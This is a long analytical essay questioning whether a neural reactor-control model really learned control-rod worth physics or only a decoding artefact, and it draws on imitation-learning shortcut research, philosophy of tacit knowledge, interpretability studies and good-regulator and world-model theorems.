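Every command in the reactor records begins with the final position of bank 1. Bank 2 moves alone in 30% of the records, and if an unmoved bank is listed at its starting position, bank 1's entry in those records is always 180. In the other 70%, bank 1 moves and its final position varies. If those final positions were spread evenly over the remaining 180 positions, each would account for about 0.4% of the records, making 180 77 times as likely as any other position. Once the network has written 180, the command so far matches only the records in which bank 2 moves alone.

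An imitator that always took this likeliest value would use bank 2 in every run, and its divergence from the training mix would be

1 × ln(1/0.3) ≈ 1.20

The largest reactor model has a divergence of 0.55. An imitator that had learned only the most common first number, and nothing about power, would have a divergence more than twice as high, so divergence alone cannot show optimisation.

The effect doesn't require fully greedy decoding. At a temperature of 0.7, the share of commands that leave bank 1 at 180 would rise from 30% to about 73%, or to 58% if the network writes the position digit by digit. These figures ignore the goal, which matters in practice. For any one goal, bank 1 also tends to end up at similar positions in the records where it moves alone, though the timing and speed of the movement cause some variation. These positions can be more likely than 180 when records of bank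 2 moving alone are scarce, for example for cuts too deep for bank 2 to make alone. The network should rarely choose two-bank moves, because they scatter bank 1 over many positions even when the goal is the same. The expected result is a large majority of moves by bank 2 alone, a minority by bank 1 alone and very few by both. The reactor model's runs had this pattern.

This remains a hypothesis, because Lee and colleagues do not state their decoding rule. One passage of their paper says the model samples from learned distributions, while another says it generates point predictions. Their public code includes the program that ran the tests, and the generation settings there should show which rule they used.

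The hypothesis would explain why the model trained on 1,000 records already showed the preference at full strength. A network needs very little data to learn that one number is far more common than any other, but much more to learn how far a bank must move.

The comparison with held-out records is also some evidence against plain sampling, provided it used the same decoding rule as the simulator runs. In the records where only bank 2 had moved, the largest model's position for bank 1 was off by 2.5 steps on average, so it nearly always left bank 1 alone or close to its starting point. Plain sampling from a model that reproduced the data faithfully would have moved bank 1 more often. If it had moved bank 1 in 40% of these cases, by an average of 27 steps, the average error would have been about 11 steps. Greedy decoding and a learned preference for the steep bank would both leave bank 1 alone,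 so the comparison can't distinguish between them.

### Two predictions for the mirrored start

The experiment with the mirrored start can distinguish them. The command still listed bank 1 first, so when only bank 2 moved, the recorded command now began with 100, bank 1's new starting position. Starting with the most common first number therefore still led to moving only bank 2, although bank 2 was now the fully withdrawn bank.

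| Situation | If the model picks the steep bank | If the likeliest first number decides |
|---|---|---|
| Usual start, power increase | Bank 2 | Bank 2 |
| Usual start, modest cut | Bank 2 | Bank 2 |
| Mirrored start, power increase | Bank 1 | Bank 1 |
| Mirrored start, modest cut | Bank 1 | Bank 2 |

The predictions differ only for modest cuts from the mirrored start. If the model picks the steep bank, bank 1 should take over most of bank 2's former share, which was about 80% of runs. If the choice depends on the first number, as the decoding hypothesis holds, bank 1 should handle the increases and little else. Bank 1's actual share was 41%, which fits the decoding hypothesis well if around two fifths of the targets were increases.

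We can estimate that share from the results of the better hand-built controller. It hit 16.9% of the large decreases, roughly two thirds of the targets in one other category, and all the targets in the remaining four, for an overall success rate of 75.8%. These figures imply that large decreases made up between 20 and 26% of all targets. Large changes in either direction made up about 42% of targets, so roughly 40 to 50% of the large changes were increases.

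If smaller changes were divided in the same way, the model did not switch to the steep bank for decreases. Assuming 40% of those changes were increases, it used bank 2 alone for 66% of decreases from the usual start and 79% from the mirrored one. Assuming 50%, that rise is larger. The steep-bank hypothesis predicts a sharp fall in both cases. Even if every missed mirrored run was a futile attempt to raise the power with bank 2, the 79% would drop only to 62%, which is not a sharp fall from 66%.

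The estimate is far from conclusive because it rests on rounded percentages and on the assumption about smaller changes. Neither hypothesis predicts the 11.6% of mirrored runs in which both banks moved together. Still, the results from the mirrored start fit a fixed statistical preference for bank 2 at least as well as they fit a rule about steepness, although the paper presents them as its main evidence for that rule.

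### Shortcuts in other learned controllers

Imitators in other fields often reach the right action by relying on the wrong regularity. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan et al., 2019) called this causal misidentification, now better known as causal confusion. An imitator can observe everything the expert observed, but the records do not show which observations made the expert act. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to locate the bowl and reach beside it, which works in every demonstration but fails when somebody moves the bowl.

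The misleading clue is often the controller's own past behavior. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies policies that see a history of observations and learn to repeat the previous action, because experts usually do the same. Similarly, a driving policy that receives the car's speed can learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and then it never pulls away.

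Researchers disagree about the cause of such failures. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that some earlier work attributes them instead to covariate shift, in which a policy's small errors lead to situations that its training data do not cover, where it makes larger errors. That explanation cannot apply to the reactor model, which issues one command per run and never receives the resulting state as input.

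More data may not remove a shortcut learned by imitation. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* shows that, for one component of a robot policy, copying an input is the exact solution to the imitation problem, so the shortcut would remain with any amount of data. The paper concludes that causal confusion is still a "standing hazard" of imitation learning, with different fixes for different cases, none of which has been shown to work in another case. The reactor model's preference for bank 2 could have persisted across all three datasets for the same reason.

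Most fixes involve some intervention. De Haan and colleagues trained policies for many possible causal structures at once, then used targeted trials to find the right one, though they tested this only in simplified settings. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the state in which a run begins to identify the confusing inputs and hide them from the policy. This did nearly as well as removing those inputs by hand on two simple simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and reaching with a jointed arm, while plain imitation did poorly. Learning a reward from people's preferences does not reliably avoid the problem. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments on three robot tasks in which the learned reward was causally confused even after many comparisons.

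Datasets assembled from separate parts are especially prone to the problem. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) divides what a robot observes into task-relevant factors, such as the instruction and the object's position, and irrelevant ones, such as the camera angle. A policy has learned a shortcut if its action depends on the irrelevant factors. This can happen whenever the two kinds of factor are correlated in the training data.

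For a dataset made of two equal parts that have no values in common, they derive the strength of that correlation as

normalised mutual information = 4 / (C + 4)

Mutual information measures how much knowing one factor helps predict another. Its normalised version ranges from 0, when knowing one doesn't help at all, to 1, when each determines the other. C measures the variety within the two parts as the sum of their entropies in bits. If each part contains a single camera angle and a single task, C is 0 and the task can be predicted exactly from the angle. If each part has four equally common angles and four equally common tasks, C is 8 and the normalised mutual information falls to 0.33.

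Xing and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot arm. Half the demonstrations paired one range of camera angles with one set of object positions, and the other half paired a different range with a different set. At test time they swapped the pairings, so that a policy relying on the camera angle would move to the wrong position. They tried three policies, including π0, a large model pretrained on extensive robot data. When the halves varied too little internally or differed too much from each other, all three policies followed the camera angle and never succeeded. They began to succeed as the halves became more varied or more alike. But raising the number of camera angles from two to ten, with a separate angle for each task, reduced one policy's success to zero.

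The same thing happened on a physical arm. After training on two objects, each filmed from a different camera angle, π0 succeeded in 20% of tests with the angles swapped. Its shortcut score was 0.6, where 0 means no shortcut. After π0 was also trained on demonstrations of a third object, filmed from both angles, its shortcut score fell to 0 and its success rate rose to 75%.

The reactor dataset with two starting positions has a similar structure. Each half has a single, different starting position and its own sampling of commands. The starting position matters physically, so relying on it is not a shortcut as Xing and colleagues define the term. But the network can use it merely as a label for which half to imitate. With only two starting positions in the data, a two-entry lookup table and a rule about steepness can produce identical behaviour, and distinguishing them requires testing the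 network on starting positions it has never seen.

### Regularities that come from physics

Most of these regularities, however, are arguably physics in another form. The density of a bank's outcomes depends on its differential worth, so a network that reproduces how often each bank appears at each goal has learned something about rod worth, if only through frequencies. The simulator's equations produced every outcome in the records, so learning the data can also mean learning the physics.

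This is a fair point about outcomes, but not about the preference, because the density also depends on q, which the researchers choose. In the example of the strong and weak actuators, they could draw the strong actuator's commands from a narrower range, so that its outcomes also spread evenly from −10% to +10%. At a 5% change, the imitator would then use each actuator half the time, instead of using the weak one in five cases out of six, even though the actuators haven't changed. A preference based on a physical principle would not change with the sampling.

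The regularity in the first number comes from listing bank 1 first and from the share of records in which bank 1 stays still, so it depends even less on the reactor. If the records had listed bank 2 first, the most common first number would have been 100, bank 2's starting position, and greedy decoding would have favoured moving bank 1 alone. Physics would still determine how far the chosen bank has to move.

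## Implicit knowledge: what it would mean for a controller to know a principle

Lee and colleagues write that their model "has internalized this asymmetry" between the two banks and applies "learned principles" when it picks one. A fixed statistical preference for bank 2 would produce many of the same commands, so the claim has to be about the network's internal workings as well as its commands. Implicit knowledge is information that guides a system's behaviour in a general way, although the system does not state it and nobody programmed it in. Philosophers usually call it tacit knowledge and have long argued about when a system has it.

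### Knowing how and knowing that

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something, such as ride a bicycle, from knowing that something is true, such as that Paris is the capital of France. He was attacking the view that people must first consult a rule and then apply it in order to act intelligently. People can consult a rule well or badly. If consulting it well required consulting a further rule, and so on, nobody would ever act. Some intelligent action must therefore rest on abilities that don't require consulting a rule first.

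So a controller can be competent without a written rule about rod worth. In Ryle's sense, the largest reactor model clearly knows how to hit a power target. But Ryle also distinguished intelligent abilities, which adjust to circumstances, from mere habits. An operator who always reaches for bank 2 has a habit. We would naturally say that an operator who would switch to bank 1 if it were the one in the middle of the core knows that worth depends on position, even if they could never put it into words.

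Ryle thought that knowing how to do something was distinct from knowing that something is true. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that knowing how is a kind of knowing that, and philosophers still disagree. Either way, one has to say which rule the competent system knows.

### Many rules fit the same behaviour

Linguistics has a similar problem. English speakers follow rules of grammar that they can rarely state, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* traces the term "tacit knowledge" to the need to distinguish this kind of knowledge from the ordinary kind. In 1970 the philosopher W. V. Quine objected that many different sets of rules describe the same speech equally well. If speakers cannot state any of these sets, it is unclear what makes one of them the set they know.

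Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, describes a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its answers might fit both the rule that pointy ears mean a cat and the rule that slitted pupils do. A picture of an animal with floppy ears and slitted pupils would distinguish these two rules. But other pairs of rules agree on every possible input, so no behavioural test can distinguish them.

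Evans (1981), in *Reply*, answered Quine with a tiny language of ten names and ten predicates, which combine into 100 sentences. One theory gives the meaning of each sentence separately, in 100 statements. Another has one statement for each name and each predicate, plus a rule for combining them. Both theories assign the same meanings to the sentences, but Evans argued that they describe different speakers. A speaker who fits the shorter theory has a single state that explains their understanding of all ten sentences containing the name "a". That speaker can understand a new sentence made of familiar parts, and an injury that destroys the state for "a" leaves them unable to understand any of the ten. A speaker who fits the longer theory has to learn every sentence separately and can lose any one without losing the others. As Wright (1986) describes this view, a good theory of meaning has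 to reflect the causal structure of the physical states behind a speaker's dispositions.

Martin Davies developed this into a general criterion in 1987 and in 1990 considered whether neural networks could meet it. A system tacitly knows a rule if one internal state or mechanism is the common cause of all the behaviour the rule covers. Budding lists two further conditions from Davies's account. The system's inputs and outputs must represent something, and the inputs that the rule treats alike must share a property that engages the common mechanism.

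Evans did not regard tacit knowledge as belief, because a person can use a belief for many purposes, while a tacitly known rule of grammar serves only one. A controller could tacitly know which bank is best for a power cut and be unable to use that information for anything else.

### The rule about worth, premise by premise

The inputs and outputs of the reactor model obviously stand for something, namely powers and rod movements. The rest of the criterion is easier to apply if one splits "act with the bank where worth per step is highest" into the steps of an argument:

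1. A bank's worth per step depends on its position, as the worth curve describes.
2. The banks are now at certain positions.
3. The bank to move is the one with more worth per step.

To know the first premise, a network must use a single mechanism to compute an actuator's worth from its position, for both banks and at every position. A network with a separate mechanism for each bank knows two narrower rules.

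The controller has to receive the second premise as an input. Lee and colleagues' original models never received the starting positions, so "use the steeper bank" and "use bank 2" were the same rule for them. Only the later model, trained from two starting positions, could have learned the general rule.

The third premise holds only if the same comparison of worths settles the choice in every case. A controller that calculates worth only to decide how far a bank should travel satisfies the first premise but not the third.

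### Four controllers with the same output

In a hypothetical reactor, two equal banks follow the idealised worth curve. Bank 1 is always fully withdrawn, at step 180, and bank 2 sits at one of the 61 positions from step 60 to step 120. Four controllers each choose which bank to move for a small power cut, and a separate routine calculates how far to move it. All four choose bank 2 every time.

| Controller | How it picks | General rule it knows | Its pick with bank 1 at 100 and bank 2 at 180 |
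|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Finds the entry for bank 2's position among 61 entries | None | No entry |
| Habit | Always outputs "bank 2" | Use bank 2 | Bank 2 |
| Position rule | Picks the bank nearer to step 90, the middle of the core | Use the bank nearer the middle | Bank 1 |
| Worth calculator | Computes both banks' worth per step and picks the larger | Use the bank with more worth per step | Bank 1 |

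The lookup table has a separate cause for each of its 61 choices, so by the criterion it knows no general rule, not even "use bank 2". The habit's choices do share one very simple cause. Showing that a network knows the physics therefore requires finding both a single cause and what that cause responds to. If the first-number explanation of the reactor model's preference is right, the model is like the habit, because one tendency (leave bank 1 where it is) causes most of its choices.

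The position rule is harder to classify. In this idealised core it agrees with the worth calculator at all 32,761 pairs of positions, and it too has a single mechanism. If the principle were a single rule, the position rule would count as knowing it. Splitting the principle into premises distinguishes the position rule from the worth calculator, because nothing in the position rule corresponds to worth. The position rule relies on a fact about the core that is useful only as long as worth peaks in the middle and the banks are equally strong.

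Damaging these controllers would distinguish some of them from each other. Deleting one entry from the table would disable its choice at one position and leave the other 60 intact, whereas breaking the single mechanism in any of the others would disable all 61 choices. Cutting off information about rod positions would disable every controller except the habit. Neither kind of damage would distinguish the position rule from the worth calculator.

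Retraining can tell these controllers apart. Suppose engineers replace bank 1's rods with ones that are 1.5 times as strong, and retrain each controller on a single new case, with bank 1 at step 120 and bank 2 at step 100. A step of bank 1 is now worth 2.25 times an average step of bank 2, and a step of bank 2 is worth 1.94 times that average, so the right choice is bank 1. The table gains one entry. The habit can fit the new case only by switching to bank 1 everywhere, which ruins its original 61 choices. The position rule can fit it by moving its reference point from step 90 to somewhere above step 110, and the worth calculator can do so by raising its figure for the strength of bank 1.

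With bank 1 at step 60 and bank 2 at step 80, a case absent from both controllers' training, the worths are again 2.25 and 1.94 because the worth curve is symmetric. Bank 1 is again the right choice, and the worth calculator picks it. The retrained position rule picks bank 2 because step 80 is closer to its new reference point. A real network can absorb a new example in many more ways, but we can still test it by changing one thing and checking which untrained cases change with it.

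### Mixed mechanisms

Real networks are messier than any of these four. The criterion gives a yes-or-no answer, but knowing a principle may be a matter of degree. A controller might use one mechanism for most positions and memorised exceptions for the rest.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) distinguishes three tiers of understanding by what researchers can find inside a network. At the lowest tier, the network has an internal feature that responds to one thing in its different forms. At the next, it connects such features into facts and can track them as they change. At the highest, a compact circuit generates answers that the network would otherwise have to memorise. In the reactor controller, these would be a feature for worth per step, an up-to-date record of each bank's worth, and a single circuit that picks the bank from any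 position.

Their main example of the highest tier is a small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained in 2023 to add numbers modulo 113. Adding modulo 113 means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 55 + 71 gives 13. The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose sharply to nearly 100%. The network had learned to treat each number as an angle on a circle and to add by combining rotations, which handles the remainder because a full turn returns to the start.

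Nanda and colleagues then disabled parts of the network, much as Evans had imagined an injury doing to a speaker. At various points in training, they switched off the rotation circuit and measured how well the rest of the network performed, then switched off the rest and tested the circuit alone. The circuit, which worked for any sum, had formed while the network was still relying on memorised answers. Accuracy on new sums jumped only later, when a penalty on large weights had removed the memorised answers. For part of its training, then, the network contained both a lookup table and a rule. It seems more accurate to say how many of its answers came from the rule than to say that it either knew the rule or didn't.

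In large language models, the mixture of mechanisms tends to remain. When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 added 36 and 59, one mechanism estimated the sum at around 92, while others worked out that its last two digits were 95 and its last digit was 5. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" of mechanisms and conclude that even broad success cannot show whether a model relies on a few unifying mechanisms or many shallow ones. In tests of logical reasoning, researchers also found a circuit that processed the form of an argument correctly but was often overridden by mechanisms that responded to how plausible the content was. A reactor controller could likewise contain a sound calculation of worth that a habit usually overrides.

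Some evidence suggests that the general parts of a large model can be separated from the case-by-case parts. Beckmann and Queloz describe an experiment by Merullo and colleagues (2025), who removed the components whose weights matter for only a few inputs. The model became much worse at reciting memorised text and answering questions from memory, but its logical reasoning remained largely intact.

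### Networks without a single common cause

Davies doubted that neural networks could meet the criterion. They usually represent a thing as a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern varies with context. The word "coffee" produces somewhat different activity in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". If the two patterns share no property, there may be nothing to engage the same mechanism both times, and so no common cause.

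Budding replies that this demands too much. Language models convert words into lists of numbers, with similar lists for words with similar meanings, and this similarity may be enough for the same mechanism to process them. The evidence comes from a 2022 experiment in which Meng and colleagues edited a single stored association in a language model, for example to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then gave the new location even when prompts were worded differently, while most unrelated answers stayed the same, as we would expect if the answers about the location had a common cause.

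The effect was not perfect, and Budding calls the evidence preliminary. Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that editing other parts of the network worked about as well as editing the part where the fact seemed to be stored. A successful edit therefore doesn't reliably show where the common cause is, or whether it is in one place.

The reply is also weaker for rods than for words. A controller that knows the rule about worth has to treat banks at steps 120 and 100 like banks at steps 60 and 80. These pairs of numbers are not similar as inputs, so the network's later layers have to connect the two cases by computing something they share, such as the difference in worth.

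### Is a reliable pattern enough?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system has a belief if treating it as having that belief reliably predicts its behaviour across a wide range of situations, whatever its inner structure. This view has much to recommend it to engineers, since two controllers that issue the same commands in every situation are equally safe to run.

But it doesn't support the claim about the reactor model. From a single starting position, the rule "it uses bank 2" predicts the controller's choices as well as "it uses the steeper bank" does, and is simpler. The steeper-bank rule also predicts the choices poorly from the mirrored start.

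The standard counterexample to views like Dennett's is a machine that Ned Block described in 1981, which holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Most people would say that it understands nothing. One answer is that no such table could exist for real conversation, so success across a wide range of cases is good evidence of something more than lookup. That answer doesn't work for a reactor with two banks, because the table could exist. With a hundred power targets for each of the 32,761 pairs of positions, it would need about 3.3 million entries, far fewer than the reactor model's 360 million weights.

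Two networks that behave identically on every possible input can still differ internally in ways that matter later. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's response to every input it can receive. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues gave the second network the same layout and random starting weights, then trained it in the standard way to reproduce the first one's output.

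The skull is nearly symmetric. In the bred network, the symmetry appears in the early layers and the same parts of the network draw both halves, whereas in the trained network it appears only in the final output. Kumar and colleagues then varied individual weights. In the bred network, this could open the skull's mouth or make it wink while the rest of the picture stayed intact. In the trained network, it distorted the picture and nearly always broke the symmetry. They call the trained network's organisation fractured, because separate pieces do the work of one concept, and entangled, because changing one feature disturbs others. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025), which builds on this work, makes the general point that two representations can match in everything we observe and still differ under intervention.

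The two banks in a reactor are like the two halves of the skull, since the same physics governs both. A fractured controller would have learned about each bank separately, so correcting how it represents the link between worth and position for bank 1 would change nothing for bank 2. The comparison is limited because the skull networks are tiny and each produces only one picture, and Kumar and colleagues leave open whether training on many examples would eventually unify such pieces. They also point out that it is hard to tell from a model's outputs whether its knowledge is unified. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly but got the same sum wrong for chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake, either because it had acquired one general way of adding or because its training had covered more cases.

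### Five claims, from weakest to strongest

Saying that a controller has learned the principle about rod worth can mean any of five things, ordered here by the strength of the claim. A stronger claim does not always imply a weaker one. For example, a controller can encode worth to calculate distances and still pick the wrong bank because it learned to default to that bank.

1. The behaviour fits the principle. In the cases tested, the controller picks the bank with more worth per step. All four imaginary controllers do this. The reactor model mostly does too from its usual start, although an unknown share of those runs left it no choice.
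2. The behaviour follows the principle under change. When the positions or strengths of the banks change, the choice changes accordingly. The table and the habit fail at once, and the position rule fails when the banks' strengths change. For the reactor model, swapping the starting positions gave at best a mixed result.
3. The quantity is encoded. Worth per step can be read from the network's internal activity, for instance with a probe, a small model trained for the purpose. Lee and colleagues infer "a stable internal representation" from the rise in accuracy as the training data grew, but a lookup table also becomes more accurate as it fills up.
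4. The quantity is used. Changing the encoded worth inside the network changes which bank it picks.
5. One mechanism serves all cases. The same mechanism supplies the worth of both banks at every position and settles the choice each time. This is what Evans and Davies required, and it gives the best reason to expect the right choice from positions that nobody has tried.

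## World models: whether good control requires a model of the system

We might be able to determine what the reactor network has learned without looking inside it. The largest network comes within 5% of its target in 97% of runs. If any controller this good must contain a model of the system it controls, then the network contains a model of the reactor, which presumably includes how the worth of each bank depends on its position.

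Many researchers accept that competence requires a model. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains language models to simulate the environments that AI agents work in, cites a 2025 theorem as proof that general-purpose agents need one. But *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for predictors of how a system changes, video generators, learned simulators, and systems that predict observations and actions together. The argument about rod worth requires the controller to have an internal structure that can be used to predict the effects of actions, including those it doesn't take.

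### The good regulator theorem

The classic source is Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). They wanted to prove that regulation requires building a model, and they thought the result would apply to the brain as well as to machines.

In their setup, events S occur in a system, a regulator responds with events R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. Regulation is successful when the outcomes vary as little as possible, which they measure by entropy:

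H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

The theorem states that the simplest of the most successful regulators responds to the system through a fixed mapping, R = h(S).

The proof starts with a regulator that sometimes responds to the same event in two ways, with different outcomes. This regulator is not optimal, because it could lower the entropy by shifting towards the response whose outcome is already more common. An optimal regulator can therefore vary its response to an event only among responses that have the same outcome. Since this variation doesn't lower the entropy, the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same event.

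Conant and Ashby call this mapping a model of the system. They use the word very loosely, because h can be any function of the state, including a lookup table or a constant rule such as "move bank 2 by ten steps, whatever the state". Low entropy also doesn't guarantee good control, since a regulator that shut the reactor down every time would have perfectly predictable outcomes.

In the last step of their proof, Conant and Ashby choose arbitrarily among responses that have the same outcome. If two banks had the same outcome for a given cut, a regulator that always used bank 1 would be as simple and successful as one that always used bank 2. The theorem can therefore explain, at most, why a controller would keep using the same bank for a given cut, but not why it would favour bank 2.

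### When a regulator has to keep a model

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, complained that the original theorem's paper might have the most misleading title and summary he had seen on a mathematics paper. In his first repair, the regulator receives sensor data instead of direct access to the state. An optimal regulator with no unnecessary variation then behaves like one that estimates the state and acts on the estimate. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* builds on this version and allows for noise. But a regulator that behaves this way might not estimate the state, because it could produce the same responses by some other method.

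Wentworth's second repair closes this gap by adding a memory limit. For example, a controller might read a long sensor log, keep only a short note about it, and then learn its task. If the task is always the same small power cut, the note only needs to contain "bank 2, ten steps". If the task could be any cut or increase, with either bank out of service, the note has to contain the positions of both banks.

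In general, the note must be equivalent to P(S | X), the probability of each system state S given the data X, if four conditions hold:

- The controller makes optimal decisions.
- Information arrives in at least two rounds, and the controller must store something in between.
- It stores as little as possible.
- The tasks are varied enough that any two different sets of probabilities would call for different decisions in at least one of them.

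This is a model in a much more useful sense, and pressure from varied tasks is what produces it.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, repaired the theorem differently, to account for the many artificial-life systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. In their version, an observer interprets changes inside the regulator as updates to beliefs about its environment. This version applies much more widely, but the observer supplies the model, which may be trivial. The theorem therefore can't establish that a network contains any information about rod worth.

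### Integral action and the internal model principle

Control engineers have a more precise result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham published in 1976. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) describes it as a formal version of the good regulator idea for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes. The principle applies to feedback controllers, which keep measuring the error and adjusting. If such a controller completely removes the effect of a persistent disturbance, and still does so when the machine's properties change slightly, it must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance.

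Integral action is the simplest example. Let e be how far a reactor's power is above its target, in percentage points. Half of any excess disappears by itself each minute, an outside influence adds 2 points each minute, and the controller makes an adjustment u:

next e = 0.5 × e + u + 2

Without any adjustment, the error e settles at 4. A controller that responds in proportion to the error, with u = −0.5 × e, brings it down to 2. This controller can't bring the error to zero, because it would then make no adjustment to cancel the disturbance. Integral action responds to a running total q of past errors, for example with u = −0.2 × q. The total can settle only when the error is zero. In this example, q is then 10, and the adjustment of −2 cancels the disturbance.

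The controller's internal model is the rule "next q = q", which q follows when there is no error. A constant disturbance follows the same rule. The controller would need two integrators to cancel a disturbance that grows steadily, and an oscillator of the same frequency to cancel one that oscillates.

This model contains almost no information about the machine. If each adjustment had twice the effect, the error in the example would still go to zero. The controller only has to adjust in the right direction and not by too much, and because it can measure what its last adjustment did, it has less need to predict the effect. A feedback controller could therefore hold a reactor's power steady with either bank without information about how worth varies with position. In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks made a similar point about intelligence in general when he argued that the world is its own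 best model.

Lee and colleagues describe their setting as closed-loop simulation, but the reactor network cannot correct its command during a run. It therefore needs information that an integral controller can do without, namely the right command for each goal. This differs from a world model, which predicts the effects of commands.

### Adapting to a changed environment

Success after the environment changes may be stronger evidence that an agent has a world model than success at one fixed task. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) studied agents that must still make good decisions after someone intervenes in their environment. The agents are told what has changed but can't retrain. In this setting, a causal model is a graph of which variables affect which, together with the probabilities that link them.

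Researchers have proved that if an agent decides optimally after every one of a large family of changes to its environment, one can reconstruct a causal model of that environment from the agent's decisions alone. These changes include fixing any variable at a value, shifting it by a constant, and random mixtures of such changes. The reconstruction covers every variable that affects the agent's success, except in rare, finely balanced environments. When the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the error in the reconstructed probabilities grows in proportion to the shortfall. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to make nearly optimal decisions after such changes.

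For example, a monitor might have to report whether a hidden valve is open or stuck. The valve sticks with probability p, which is below one half, so the best report is "open". An experimenter jams the valve in a random fraction q of cases and tells the monitor the value of q. The probability that the valve is stuck becomes q + (1 − q)p, and the best report changes once this exceeds one half. If the monitor changes its report at q = 0.375, the experimenter can infer from that decision that p is 0.2. Richens and Everitt's proof uses the mixtures at which decisions change to recover the causal graph as well as the probabilities.

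Their theorems cover only tasks in which the decision doesn't affect the environment, such as diagnosis and prediction, so they don't apply to moving control rods. Richens and Everitt expect that the results can be extended to tasks in which the decision does affect the environment, because the restriction mainly simplifies the proofs.

### Recovering a model from choices between goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers agents that do act on their environment. Its theorem, which is the one *Qwen-AgentWorld* cites, varies the goals instead of the environment.

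The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, each reachable from every other. An action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P(s′ | s, a), and a world model is an estimate of these probabilities. The agent sees the full state and doesn't choose its actions at random. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest one. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent was built or trained.

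Suppose a worn rod drive responds to an insertion command only 70% of the time, and an engineer wants to extract this figure from an agent's behaviour. The engineer offers the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- Press button A, then attempt the insertion ten times (withdrawing the rod again after each success), with at most k successes.
- Press button B, then make the same ten attempts, with more than k successes.

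The agent's first button press commits it to A or B. B is more likely to succeed when k is small, and A becomes more likely to succeed as the engineer raises k. The chance of at most six successes is 35% and the chance of at most seven is 62%, so a perfect agent switches to A at k = 7. The procedure estimates the probability of success as (k − ½) divided by the number of attempts, which gives 0.65 for ten attempts. With 100 attempts, the switch comes at k = 70 and the estimate is 0.695. Repeating this for every state, action and result recovers the whole world model.

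An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. Writing P for the true probability, Richens and colleagues prove that the error is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The depth n is one more than twice the number of attempts. For the worn drive and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.15 with ten attempts and 0.05 with 100. For any δ below 1, the bound approaches zero as n grows. Even an agent that often fails at very long goals must therefore have learned an accurate model if it meets the condition.

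An experiment tested a simpler version of the extraction procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. As the agents' training grew from 500 to 10,000 steps, the average error for the longest goals fell from 0.155 to 0.031. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's competence condition. However, the agents planned with explicit models learned during training, so the experiment does not test whether a network without an explicit model acquires one anyway.

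Richens and colleagues prove the opposite for agents that pursue only immediate goals. If every goal concerns the state right after the first action, even a perfect agent's choices put no limits on the transition probabilities. The choices reveal at most which action is best. They would also be optimal in an environment where all actions had identical effects, whatever the transition probabilities were, so behaviour reveals least when the actions are completely redundant.

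*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below one half, and to agents that cannot see the full state. The limit on δ is needed because an agent that tossed a coin between the two buttons would always achieve at least half the best success rate, but its choices would reveal nothing. The paper also reduces the variety of goals needed. The extension to agents that cannot see the full state works only because the goals still refer to the true state. An agent whose goals refer only to what it observes can be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

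Nayebi replaces competence at every goal with competence on average, and again finds that one-step goals don't require an accurate model. The proof relies on a simple formula. If an agent has two options with success probabilities u₁ and u₂, and it picks the worse one in a share w of cases, its relative loss of success is

loss = w × |u₁ − u₂| / max(u₁, u₂)

If one option succeeds 90% of the time and another 30%, an agent whose loss is at most 5% can pick the worse one no more than 7.5% of the time, so it must somehow distinguish the two. But suppose the options are two control banks that would hit the target 99% and 97% of the time. A controller that always picked the worse bank would lose only 2%, and if both banks were equally reliable, it would lose nothing. Good performance requires a controller to distinguish between options only when a wrong choice would cause a significant loss, which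 is often not the case with redundant actuators.

### One command per task

The reactor network easily satisfies the spirit of the original good regulator theorem, which counts a fixed rule for turning targets into commands as a "model". The stronger results all require something the reactor task lacks.

| Result | Condition | Reactor network |
|---|---|---|
| Wentworth's repaired theorem | The controller stores as little as possible | It has 360 million weights, about 450 for every number in its largest training set |
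| Internal model principle | Feedback while a disturbance persists | It gets no feedback during a run |
| Causal models from adaptation | Good decisions after many changes, without retraining | It faced one change of starting positions, and its training covered both |
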